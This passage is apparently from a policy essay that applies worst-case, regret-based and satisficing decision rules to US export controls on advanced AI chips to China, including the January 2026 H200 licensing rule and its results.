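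Defenders of precaution accept that the list of worst cases needs a limit. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster holds that a doom scenario should reach a minimal level of plausibility before anyone acts on it, a condition Henry Shue has called the "anti-paranoia requirement". Future 1 easily meets it, since serious forecasters expect very fast progress and Huawei still makes only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. But most of the disasters that critics of the controls fear would meet it too.

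In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the worst outcome against the best. If α is the weight on the worst, a policy's score is α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff). The three policies score

- Deny: 35α + 50(1 − α)
- Cap: 20α + 65(1 − α)
- Sell: 0α + 90(1 − α)

Sell scores highest until α reaches about 0.53, and Deny scores highest after that. Cap never scores highest, but at the crossover it scores 41 while Deny and Sell both score 42. If Cap's worst payoff were 22 instead of 20, it would score highest there. Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything between the best and worst payoffs, so Cap scores no higher for having a payoff of 65 in two futures rather than one. Evidence about chips cannot determine α, because α measures how pessimistic the official chooses to be.

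### Allowing a range of probabilities

Maximin uses no probabilities, while expected value needs an exact probability for each future. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in between, *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker lists all the probabilities that seem reasonable, works out each policy's expected value under each of them, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule explains the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, where anything from 0 to 60 of the balls might be black. A cautious player prefers bet A, which is worth $33 on average whatever the mix, to bet B, which might be worth nothing. The same player prefers bet D, which is worth $67 on average whatever the mix, to bet C, which might be worth only $33.

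Suppose that officials accept any probability of future 1 between 10% and 60%, and split the rest equally among the other futures. The lowest expected values are 40 for Deny, 35.3 for Cap and 26.7 for Sell, so they choose Deny. If better intelligence brings the top of the range down to 40%, they choose Cap. If it brings the top down to 25%, they choose Sell. The bottom of the range makes no difference, so the choice depends on the most alarmed forecaster officials consider credible. Someone who wants denial needs only one credible forecast above 48%.

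*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two reasons for reasoning this way. Some people dislike unknown odds (*ambiguity aversion*). Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds exactly (*risk avoidance*), which is the better foundation for precaution according to the paper. The difference would matter if intelligence agencies somehow established that future 1 had exactly a 25% chance. Officials who had disliked only the vagueness would choose Sell. Officials who avoid risk might still prefer Cap or Deny, because the danger is no smaller than they had feared.

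### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s and spread through treaties. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein arranges its many versions from weak to strong.

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger. It drops the condition that the damage be serious or irreversible, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry out an activity. A European conference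 on the seas went further and came close to maximin, declaring that even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough.

Sunstein also borrows law professor Richard Stewart's classification, which distinguishes versions of the precautionary principle by what they require. The last column of the table below applies it to chips.

| Version | What it requires | What it would mean for chip sales |
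|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty about a serious harm does not rule out regulation | Officials may restrict chips before anyone proves that they help the Chinese army |
| Margin of safety | Regulators set limits below the level at which harm appears | Officials control chips somewhat weaker than those known to be dangerous |
| Best available technology | An activity must use the best safeguards, unless its supporters show that it carries no appreciable risk | Exporters may sell only with the strictest available testing and customer checks |
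| Prohibitory | Regulators ban an activity, unless its supporters show that it carries no appreciable risk | Officials refuse a licence unless the exporter shows that the sale is safe |

Sunstein thinks the weak versions of the precautionary principle are truisms, but useful when companies demand unambiguous proof of harm before they will accept regulation. Almost nobody in the chip debate rejects these versions. Even Brookings and ITIF, which want looser controls, argue from the effects of the controls and don't ask Washington to wait for certainty. The dispute is over the stronger versions. American officials have been wary of these in environmental policy, and in 2002 one of them, John Graham, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. But Sunstein observes that countries are precautionary about some risks and not others, and that the United States has been highly precautionary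 about terrorism.

### When the worst case should decide

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the situations in which maximin is a reasonable guide, adapting conditions from John Rawls. He treated this restricted rule as the core of the precautionary principle. Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, gives the conditions as follows:

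- People know nothing about the probabilities of the possible outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little, so decision-makers have little to gain by giving up the safe minimum.
- Any alternative might end in catastrophe.

Chip controls meet the condition on probabilities only loosely, because officials know a good deal about Huawei's output and something about the pace of AI progress. But if they can only put the chance of future 1 between 10% and 60%, their knowledge is too vague to choose between Deny, Cap and Sell. On a fair reading, the condition is met when officials' probability estimates are too vague to decide with, and many officials' estimates are that vague.

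The size of the sacrifice is a bigger obstacle. Deny guarantees 35 points, but it gives up as much as 55 points in future 4, where Sell scores 90, to avoid losing 40 points in future 1. That is not a small sacrifice. It is smaller for someone who is certain that AI progress will be fast, because only futures 1 and 2 remain. Deny then gives up at most 15 points compared with Sell, against the same 40 at stake in future 1. Someone certain of slow progress should choose Cap under maximin, since it scores 65 whether or not China can replace the chips. The November 2026 forecasts of faster progress therefore bring chip controls closer to meeting Gardiner's condition on how much a precaution may sacrifice, although anyone who relies on them is no longer claiming to know nothing about the odds.

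It is also unclear whether the alternatives could end in catastrophe. Sell's payoff of 0 in future 1 is the lowest in the table, but the lowest payoff need not be a disaster. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that the first country to build AI that can do almost any task better than people might be able to disable an adversary's nuclear arsenal or hack its best-kept secrets. Losing that race would be catastrophic if the fear is correct, but falling somewhat behind in military logistics would not be. Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* complains that writers on precaution rarely define "catastrophe" or explain how to compare one kind with another. Chip policy badly needs such a comparison, since some people fear a military defeat, others a trade war, and others an AI that escapes human control.

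Chip controls clearly fail the requirement that a precaution be sure to work. Even under Deny, China would still have smuggled chips, Huawei's chips and models that Chinese hackers might steal. A ban could make a dangerous Chinese lead less likely, and that may well be worth doing, but under maximin a lower chance of disaster doesn't count as a benefit. A ban also does little against a dangerous AI that an American company builds.

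Steel also objects that decisions meeting all of Gardiner's conditions are easy. Suppose that Deny scored 40 in every future, and that Sell scored 0 in future 1 and at most 45 elsewhere. Expected value would then favour Deny whenever future 1 had more than about an 11% chance, so most people would reach the same answer without maximin. Gardiner's core case gives no guidance for decisions where precaution requires large sacrifices and might fail, as with chips. *There is no core to precaution* doubts that any single rule could provide it, and points to the various practices navigators use to stay safe, which nobody can rank from weak to strong.

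### Catastrophes that restriction might cause

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they look at one danger and overlook the rest. He made this argument about environmental and health regulation, and *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein 2005) extended it to homeland security and war.

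The objection fits chip controls well. Selling chips might help China build weapons that threaten the United States, but refusing to sell them has dangers too:

- **Conflict over Taiwan.** As ICLE warned, cutting China off from Taiwan's chip factories gives Beijing less to lose from a war.
- **A less restrained race.** If controls make Chinese leaders more suspicious, each side may cut back on safety to get ahead.
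- **Loss of leverage.** Washington can threaten to withhold chips only while China needs them. If denial leads China to replace them sooner, Washington loses a threat that it might want in a worse crisis.

TIME describes a game that connects two of these dangers. In Paris, 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation of how AI might affect world politics. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. The players kept racing and spent nothing on safety research. In the game's version of 2027, one team released a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity. The game is poor evidence about the real effects of export controls, because its organisers believe that very powerful AI is near and probably dangerous, and they built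 those beliefs into the rules. But it does show that informed people can describe in some detail how a chip ban could lead to catastrophe, which is all that a strong precautionary principle requires.

Adding these dangers to the table changes what a cautious government should do. Suppose a war over Taiwan is possible in future 1 under Deny, and officials score it at −50. Deny now has the worst outcome in the table, and maximin leads to Cap, whose worst score is 20. But the war is also possible under Cap and Sell. Once officials add it to those rows, all three policies have a worst score of −50, and maximin can't rank them. The policies then differ only in how likely they make the war, which maximin ignores.

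Small differences in likelihood can matter a great deal. If officials scored the war at −1,000 and thought Deny made it one percentage point more likely, Deny's expected value would fall by about 10 points, which is more than the gap between Deny and Cap over much of the disputed range. Nobody can measure a change in the chance of war that small. Sunstein recommends that governments balance costs against benefits across all the risks at once. This is sensible, but it requires probabilities, and officials looked for a worst-case rule because they wanted to avoid needing them.

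### Steel's reply

Steel thinks that the precautionary principle can survive Sunstein's objection if people apply it with more discipline. On his account, each version of the principle combines a type of harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. People can adjust all of these to suit the case, but they must keep the precaution in proportion to the threat, which for Steel involves two tests:

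- *Consistency*: the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

Steel mentions pre-emptive war as an example. If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, then the principle cannot justify that invasion, however frightening the weapons Iraq might have had.

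Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, quotes a version of the precautionary principle that Steel favours, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Selling advanced chips to China seems to qualify, because China could use them to train models that help it design weapons or attack computer networks. But refusing all sales also seems to qualify, because of its effect on Beijing's calculations about Taiwan. This version therefore recommends both for and against Deny, so Deny fails the consistency test.

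A supporter of Deny could ask for stronger evidence than a plausible mechanism. If only actual events counted as evidence of harm, the Taiwan argument would fail, because Beijing has not invaded during four years of controls. But the case against selling would probably fail too. Researchers can show that American chips help Chinese companies build better models, yet nobody has shown that those models make the United States less safe. It is hard to find a standard of evidence that counts the danger from sales and ignores the danger from denial, unless someone picks it for that purpose.

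Milder precautions do better. A government that allows limited sales of older chips, or allows chip sales but blocks sales of the machines that make them, keeps some leverage and leaves China with a reason to keep Taiwan's factories running. To apply the efficiency test, officials then compare the costs of these measures. They may find that controls on equipment and memory, which already limit Huawei, give more protection for each lost sale than controls on finished chips.

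What the precautionary principle recommends also depends on the policy officials start from. Cap is a precaution compared with free sales, but compared with Deny it is a risky activity that itself needs restricting. In October 2022 the status quo was close to free sales, but by January 2026 officials had been refusing most advanced chips for years, so licensing the H200 looked like taking a new risk. Sunstein attributes much of the principle's appeal to *loss aversion*, the tendency to fear losses from the status quo more than one values equal gains.

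Steel's version of the precautionary principle therefore avoids contradiction, but it no longer gives much support to a complete ban. It is still useful for checking policies that officials are already considering. Boyer similarly notes that the book as a whole offers several versions of the principle that require value judgements, rather than a ready-made rule.

Export controls also lack the kind of track record that Steel partly relies on to defend precaution. He points to environmental policy, in which governments have often reacted too late to real dangers and have seldom done serious harm by reacting too early. Boyer notes that this record covers health and the environment, while Steel applies the principle more widely. The CIA could not establish how much the Western embargo had held back Soviet chipmaking, let alone what catastrophe it had prevented. In security policy more broadly,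 the invasion of Iraq is a well-known case of acting early against a threat that didn't exist.

### Who has to prove what

In export licensing, officials apply precaution mainly by deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose that a sale has a probability *q* of doing harm *H*, and that it otherwise brings a benefit *B*. On average, approving it is worthwhile if

*q* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, officials should approve the sale only when the probability of harm, *q*, is below 10%. They can't apply this rule when they have no idea what *q* is, so the decision then depends on who has to prove their case. Under a presumption of denial, the exporter must show that the sale is safe enough. Under a presumption of approval, the government must show that it is too dangerous. Case-by-case review in principle favors neither side. Because neither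 side can prove very much under deep uncertainty, the choice of presumption may decide most applications in advance.

*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the principle as a way of making firms research the risks of what they sell. That is a good reason to put the burden on exporters when the question is whether chips will be diverted, because Nvidia knows its customers better than officials do and can send staff to count the chips. It is a weaker reason when the question is how Chinese AI would affect American security, because Nvidia has no special knowledge of that and has a strong interest in the answer.

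The January 2026 rule on the H200 follows roughly this division. According to the Federal Register, it applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second that are shipped to China from the United States. The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their own chips and that no military user will get access, including over a network. It must also submit a list of the Chinese companies that will rent the chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Sunstein remarks that, when the burden of proof shifts, everything depends on what the people who bear it must show. Here, an exporter can supply evidence on every point required. It does not have to show how much the chips would improve Chinese AI, so the government must still judge the most disputed question.

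BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. An exporter therefore had a reasonable chance of getting a licence to send H200s to a company in Shanghai, but very little chance of getting one to send them to the same company's data centre in Singapore.

BIS expected the H200 rule to bring in more applications because exporters are more likely to apply when officials don't presume denial. Strict presumptions therefore have a drawback that is missing from Sachs's argument. If exporters expect denial, many won't apply, and they have no reason to collect the evidence that might change officials' minds. The government then learns less about what buyers want the chips for and stays uncertain longer.

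A presumption can avoid this problem if officials say in advance what would overcome it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that certain advanced chips leaving a factory are controlled AI chips, but manufacturers can show otherwise in several ways, such as by using a designer that BIS has approved. In April 2026 BIS extended a deadline in these provisions (Bureau of Industry and Security 2026). In November it removed some of the options for chips whose designer or its parent company is headquartered in certain places, as Morrison Foerster explains. The presumption is now harder to overcome, but companies can still find out what they need to prove.

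Officials can also apply precaution more than once without noticing. Manson makes this objection to Steel, who wants caution in the research, in the choice of decision rule and in the rule itself. In chip policy, an intelligence analyst might raise a 10% estimate to 20% to be safe. An official might then write the regulation as though the figure were 40%, and a licensing officer might refuse any application that leaves any doubt. Together they would be treating a fairly unlikely harm as almost certain, even though each was only moderately cautious.

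### What it would take to lift a control

The November 2026 rule contains some strongly precautionary language. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that access to large amounts of computing power "can be used" to train and run models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence activities that "could threaten" American security. Each step in this reasoning is a possibility. The Export Control Reform Act refers instead to items that *would* contribute significantly to another country's military potential, which is a narrower standard because many things could contribute to a threat without being likely to.

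The rule's terms are more moderate than this language suggests, and they are proportionate in the way Steel asks. Officials will review licence applications for remote access case by case, and users need a licence only above a certain amount of compute. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, on the ground that these don't pose the same threat.

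The rule is less precise about smuggling. BIS calls the risk of diversion in the five newly restricted countries "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. Officials could check the first description against trade data, since it compares these countries with others, but the second is a judgement about how much smuggling the United States should tolerate. Neither comes with a figure, so a government that wanted to get off the list could not tell from these descriptions how far it had to reduce smuggling.

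If the only justification for a control is that something could happen, no evidence could justify lifting it. Even ten years without incident wouldn't be enough, because a supporter could credit the control. Maximin is almost as demanding, since officials would have to rule out future 1 completely. Under maxmin expected utility, they would only need evidence that brings the highest credible probability of future 1 below 48% for Cap or 29% for Sell.

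Evidence about substitution would be the most useful. If China trained leading models entirely on its own chips and could make enough of them, futures 1 and 3 in the table would be ruled out. Sell would then have the least bad worst outcome, so even a government that planned only for the worst case should choose it. Chinese success in chipmaking is therefore a better reason to lift the control than Chinese restraint in using AI.

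The United States loosened its policy on the H200 in January 2026 without evidence of either kind. BIS said it acted to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. In other words, it weighed the danger of selling chips against the danger of losing the country's technological lead, and presented the sale as the precaution. Ten months later, it cited national security again when it tightened the rules on remote access.

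## Minimising regret, and the compromise of selling older chips

A government that follows maximin compares policies only by their worst outcomes. It ignores what a cautious policy gives up if the danger never appears, which could be a lot for chip controls. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that includes this loss.

### How the rule works

The *regret* of a policy in a given future is how far it falls short of the best policy available in that future:

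regret = best available payoff − payoff of the chosen policy

A government that follows *minimax regret* chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the futures. In the decision table for chip sales, the best payoffs are 40 in future 1 (Deny), 50 in future 2 (Sell), 65 in future 3 (Cap) and 90 in future 4 (Sell). These give the following regrets.

| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret |
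|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 0 | 15 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| Cap | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Sell | 40 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

Denying chips causes the most regret in future 4, when AI progress is slow and China can easily replace them. Selling them causes the most regret in future 1, when progress is fast and China can't replace them. Cap is never more than 25 points worse than the best choice, so a government that follows minimax regret chooses Cap.

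The economist Charles Manski has long favoured minimax regret for public policy. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises policy analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak assumptions. Minimax regret requires only a list of credible futures. It also measures opposite mistakes in the same way, by their size. Manski contrasts this with medical trials, where researchers usually keep the existing treatment unless the evidence for a new one passes a strict test, however much patients might lose by waiting. A presumption of denial in export licensing also treats opposite mistakes unequally.

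Minimax regret also works where maximin couldn't rank the policies, as with a war over Taiwan that scores −50 under all of them. Every policy has zero regret in that future, so the choice is still Cap. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as one reason planners like the rule. Britain's National Grid uses the rule each year to decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies it to cuts in carbon emissions, where experts disagree both about the climate and about how much weight to give future generations.

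The rule still depends heavily on which futures officials list. If they leave out future 4, the largest regrets become 15 for Deny, 20 for Cap and 40 for Sell, so Deny is the best choice under the rule. If they leave out future 1 instead, Sell's largest regret is only 5, and Sell becomes the best choice. Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use minimax rules may simply replace arbitrary probabilities with an arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

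### An option that nobody chooses

Regret also depends on which policies are available, and this is the best-known objection to the rule. Suppose an official adds an emergency option to the table that would cut China off from all chips, chipmaking tools and rented computing power at once, and punish any ally that doesn't join in. This option scores 80 in future 1, where it preserves a large lead, and 10 in the other three, where it wrecks trade and alliances for little gain.

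The best available payoff in future 1 is now 80 instead of 40, so every other policy has 40 more points of regret there.

| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | 40 | 15 | 15 | 55 | 55 |
| Cap | 60 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 60 |
| Sell | 80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 80 |
| Emergency | 0 | 40 | 55 | 80 | 80 |

The government now chooses Deny. Adding the emergency option has reversed the ranking of Deny and Cap, even though the government rejects that option and nothing about Deny or Cap has changed.

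Removing an option can have the same effect. If Washington rules out Deny as politically impossible, only Cap and Sell remain from the original three. Cap's largest regret is still 25, but Sell's falls from 40 to 20, because the best available result in future 1 is now Cap's 20 points. Minimising the largest regret then means selling freely. Cap wins in the original table only because Deny is available, even though the government doesn't choose it.

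The rule violates a principle that decision theorists call the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a policy is the sole best choice in at least one future, adding a suitable option can always make it win under the rule. Deny, Cap and Sell all meet that condition. For example, someone who wants free sales could propose a sweeping trade deal that scores 110 in future 4 and 10 in the others. The largest regrets would then be 75 for Deny, 45 for Cap, 40 for Sell and 55 for the deal, so Sell would win. An agency that writes the list of options for a minister could steer the decision by adding such options, even if it reported every payoff accurately.

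The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others, and some modern theorists agree. Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that satisfying this principle is not a virtue in itself. Violating it would count against the rule if it led people to choose a *dominated* policy, one that another policy matches in every future and beats in at least one, but Manski points out that it never does. In the example, Deny is a defensible choice with or without the emergency option.

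Other defenders replace the principle with a weaker one. Anderson and Zachary describe a set of conditions by the economist Jörg Stoye that imply minimax regret. Under one of them, a new option can't change the choice among the old ones if, in every future, some existing option does at least as well. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a similar condition. So an official can't change the result by adding bad options to the list. The emergency option matters because it does better than anything else in future 1, which means a government that sells chips there would miss an even bigger opportunity than it had thought.

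That defence is reasonable when the extra option is real, but less convincing when nobody would ever carry it out, as with the emergency measures above. The rule doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to decide which options are serious. Lost opportunities raise the same difficulty. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, note that it is unclear whether people who decide step by step should still count options they have already given up. Suppose the emergency option would have worked in 2022 but is no longer possible. An official who still counts it should choose Deny, and one who doesn't should choose Cap.

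Anderson and Zachary suggest making the rule harder to manipulate by comparing each policy with the median payoff in each future instead of the best one, because a single extreme option barely moves the median. With the payoffs here, Cap wins under that version both before and after the emergency option is added. But Anderson and Zachary also prove that a regret-based rule of the usual kind can fully satisfy the independence principle only if it amounts to maximising expected value with some set of probabilities, so someone who insists on the principle still needs probabilities for the futures.

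### The H200 decision

The closest real policy to Cap was the American decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 was older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remained banned, but far more powerful than the H20, on which Washington had reversed its policy earlier in 2025. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow the H200 sales in exchange for a 25% fee.

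The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Besides independent testing and checks on who would use the chips, it set these conditions:

- **Volume.** The H200s sent to China could have no more than half the total processing performance of those shipped to American customers since the chip went on sale. This ceiling rises only as long as Americans keep buying H200s.
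- **Supply.** Chips for China could not take up factory capacity that American customers needed for similar or better chips.
- **Security.** Exporters had to describe how the buyer would guard the chips. Cloud customers could not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

The government collected its 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States, where the tariff applied, before going on to China. Brookings notes that some commentators considered the charge an illegal fee for a licence.

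Beijing was reluctant from the start. Even before the rule took effect, the White House adviser David Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped "very few" of the chips and called the quantity trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

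Sales picked up a little after that. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to 25 October assumed no revenue from selling AI computing hardware to Chinese data centres. Nvidia actually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, about 2% of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If the tariff applied to the full price of every chip, it brought the government about $600 million.

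On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were by then in storage in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. If the figure is right, the stockpile has more than two-thirds of the computing power expected from Huawei's entire 2026 output. The figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Most of the chips can't have been part of that quarter's $2.4 billion in sales, because 600,000 chips would then have cost at most $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. They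 may have been sold earlier, or Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold.

### Whether sales make China dependent

The simplest argument for the H200 decision was that the chips would earn money for Nvidia and the government. The more ambitious one was that China would come to depend on American technology. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was blunter, equating victory in the AI race with market share. Officials had in mind Huawei's success in selling 5G mobile networks, which left many countries reliant on Chinese equipment.

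AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that the 5G comparison fails. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, because the two are tightly integrated, but an AI chip can run anyone's models. Of 103 Chinese AI models released in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. This didn't make their users dependent on American models, and it may even have helped Chinese models compete with American ones. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's order on AI exports, has acknowledged that American-built data centres abroad might run Chinese models.

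This is a strong reply to the claim that selling chips will spread American models, but a weaker one to the claim that it will keep developers using Nvidia's software. AI Frontiers itself observes that Huawei's software is less mature and that training on Chinese chips costs much more as a result. Developers who have written years of code for Nvidia's chips would also have to spend time rewriting some of it to switch. This makes them dependent on Nvidia, and a ban gives them a reason to do that work and end their dependence.

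Even so, this dependence gives Washington only limited leverage. Nvidia's chips keep working after delivery, so Washington can only threaten to withhold future shipments. That threat is also weaker because Beijing required companies to run finished models on domestic chips, so even those with H200s had to keep investing in Chinese alternatives.

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker, cheaper Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. Those orders are worth over $35 billion at list prices, about 15 times as much as the H200-generation chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October. If buying American chips creates dependence, these cards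 will therefore probably create more of it than the H200.

The main argument against the decision was that the H200 is too good to sell. AI Frontiers reports that, under Huawei's published plans, the company will not have a chip to match it until the end of 2027 at the earliest. Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". His objection is strongest if the next year or two will be decisive for AI, because China can't make an equivalent chip in that time. But an H200 sitting in a warehouse adds nothing to Chinese AI, so how much harm the policy did by November depends on how many chips reached China. Based on the reported figures, probably tens of thousands arrived through official channels, plus an unknown number through intermediaries.

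### When a middle course is a hedge

A compromise between two extremes is safe only if its results also lie between theirs. Manski shows that when a planner can give one treatment to some people and another to the rest, minimax regret leads to a split, because the planner makes both possible mistakes, each on a smaller scale. In that setting each patient's result is separate, so treating half the patients brings half the benefit. The effects of chip sales may not be proportional in this way.

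To test whether the middle policy is a good hedge, we can compare it with the average of the extremes. Averaging Deny and Sell gives 20, 42.5, 55 and 62.5 in the four futures. Cap scores 20, 45, 65 and 65, so it passes the test by doing at least as well as the average in every future. It does so because the example assumes that older chips bring in a good share of the revenue but do little military harm when progress is slow. If each of Cap's payoffs were more than 15 points lower, its largest regret would exceed 40 and Sell would be the better choice.

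In practice, limited sales could do worse than the average. If a small number of good chips is enough to train a dangerous model, a cap allows most of the harm for a fraction of the revenue. Companies that can't count on a steady supply will also keep moving to Huawei, so the sales won't preserve the market for American chips. But if the harm comes mainly from running AI on a huge scale, a cap prevents most of it, and the early sales may be disproportionately valuable.

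The H200 decision exposed another problem with the compromise, which is that Beijing can limit how many of the permitted chips Chinese companies buy. Suppose it lets them buy only a tenth of the chips they would otherwise buy, under every US policy and in every future, and that the effects of selling shrink in proportion. All the regrets then fall to a tenth of what they were. Cap is still the best choice, but the largest regrets are now 5.5 for Deny, 2.5 for Cap and 4 for Sell, so the decision matters much less than either side in Washington believed.

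The compromise does worse if Beijing buys selectively. Suppose Beijing lets companies buy all the chips on offer when China can't replace them, but only a tenth when it can. Washington then suffers the full harm of selling in future 1 but loses most of the revenue it hoped for in future 4.

| Policy | Largest regret if Beijing buys freely | Largest regret if Beijing buys selectively |
|---|---|---|
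| Deny | 55 | 15 |
| Cap | 25 | 20 |
| Sell | 40 | 40 |

A government that expects this should choose Deny. Selling older chips is therefore a hedge only if China also buys them in the futures where the sales benefit the United States.

So far Beijing has not behaved quite like this. Although Chinese chips could not replace the H200 in 2026, Beijing kept most H200s out, considerably hurting its own AI companies. It seems to have valued self-sufficiency over getting as much computing power as possible. As a result, a policy meant as a compromise worked much more like a ban for most of the year. Nvidia earned little, Huawei kept most of the protection that a ban would have given it, and relatively few H200s reached Chinese developers.

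Selling the chips was still risky. If AI progress makes them more valuable, Beijing could let in the Hong Kong stockpile within weeks, and Washington could do little to stop it. The United States has so far received only a small part of the revenue that was supposed to justify that risk. Judged on its first ten months, the H200 policy looks like a poor hedge, though the evidence is limited because nobody outside Nvidia knows why the shipments stopped. Another year of steady purchases would have strengthened the case for the policy, especially if Chinese companies had kept buying once Huawei had a comparable chip.

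## Testing policies against many futures

Maximin and minimax regret each rate a policy on a single future, the one in which it scores lowest or falls furthest short of the best policy for that future. A government could instead count the futures in which each policy does well enough. Researchers at RAND have built a method of computer testing around this idea. It has informed American decisions about water supplies and terrorism insurance, though apparently not yet about chips.

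### Good enough in how many futures

*Robust satisficing* means choosing the policy that does acceptably well in the widest range of futures. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting a good-enough option instead of searching for the best. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends robust satisficing when the odds are so uncertain that people who try to maximise expected value may be deceiving themselves.

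With a short list of futures, the calculation is simple:

robustness = futures in which the payoff is at least *t* ÷ all futures

Here *t* is the lowest payoff officials will accept. The next table uses the same invented payoffs as before to show in how many of the four futures each policy's payoff is at least *t*.

| Lowest acceptable payoff | Deny | Cap | Sell | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
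| 20 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Deny and Cap |
| 35 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Deny |
| 45 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Cap and Sell |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Sell |
| 60 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Cap and Sell |
| 65 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Cap |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Sell |

Each policy ranks first on its own at some threshold, so the result depends heavily on which threshold officials choose. Deny wins at 35 because 35 is its worst payoff, and a government that accepts that much is reasoning almost as it would under maximin. If officials require 36 instead, Deny meets the threshold in two futures rather than four.

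The count also doesn't measure how badly a policy fails. At a threshold of 45, Cap and Sell tie at three futures each, although Cap scores 20 where it fails and Sell scores 0. Officials would need a second rule to break the tie.

Engineering or law sometimes supplies the threshold, such as the water level below which a dam can't generate electricity, but chip policy has nothing comparable. The Export Control Reform Act lists the aims of controls but doesn't specify how much security or trade is enough, so officials who disagree about aims will probably disagree about the threshold too. They may find it easier to agree on separate thresholds for things they can measure, such as lost sales or the American lead in compute, than on a single threshold for overall payoff.

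### How Robust Decision Making works

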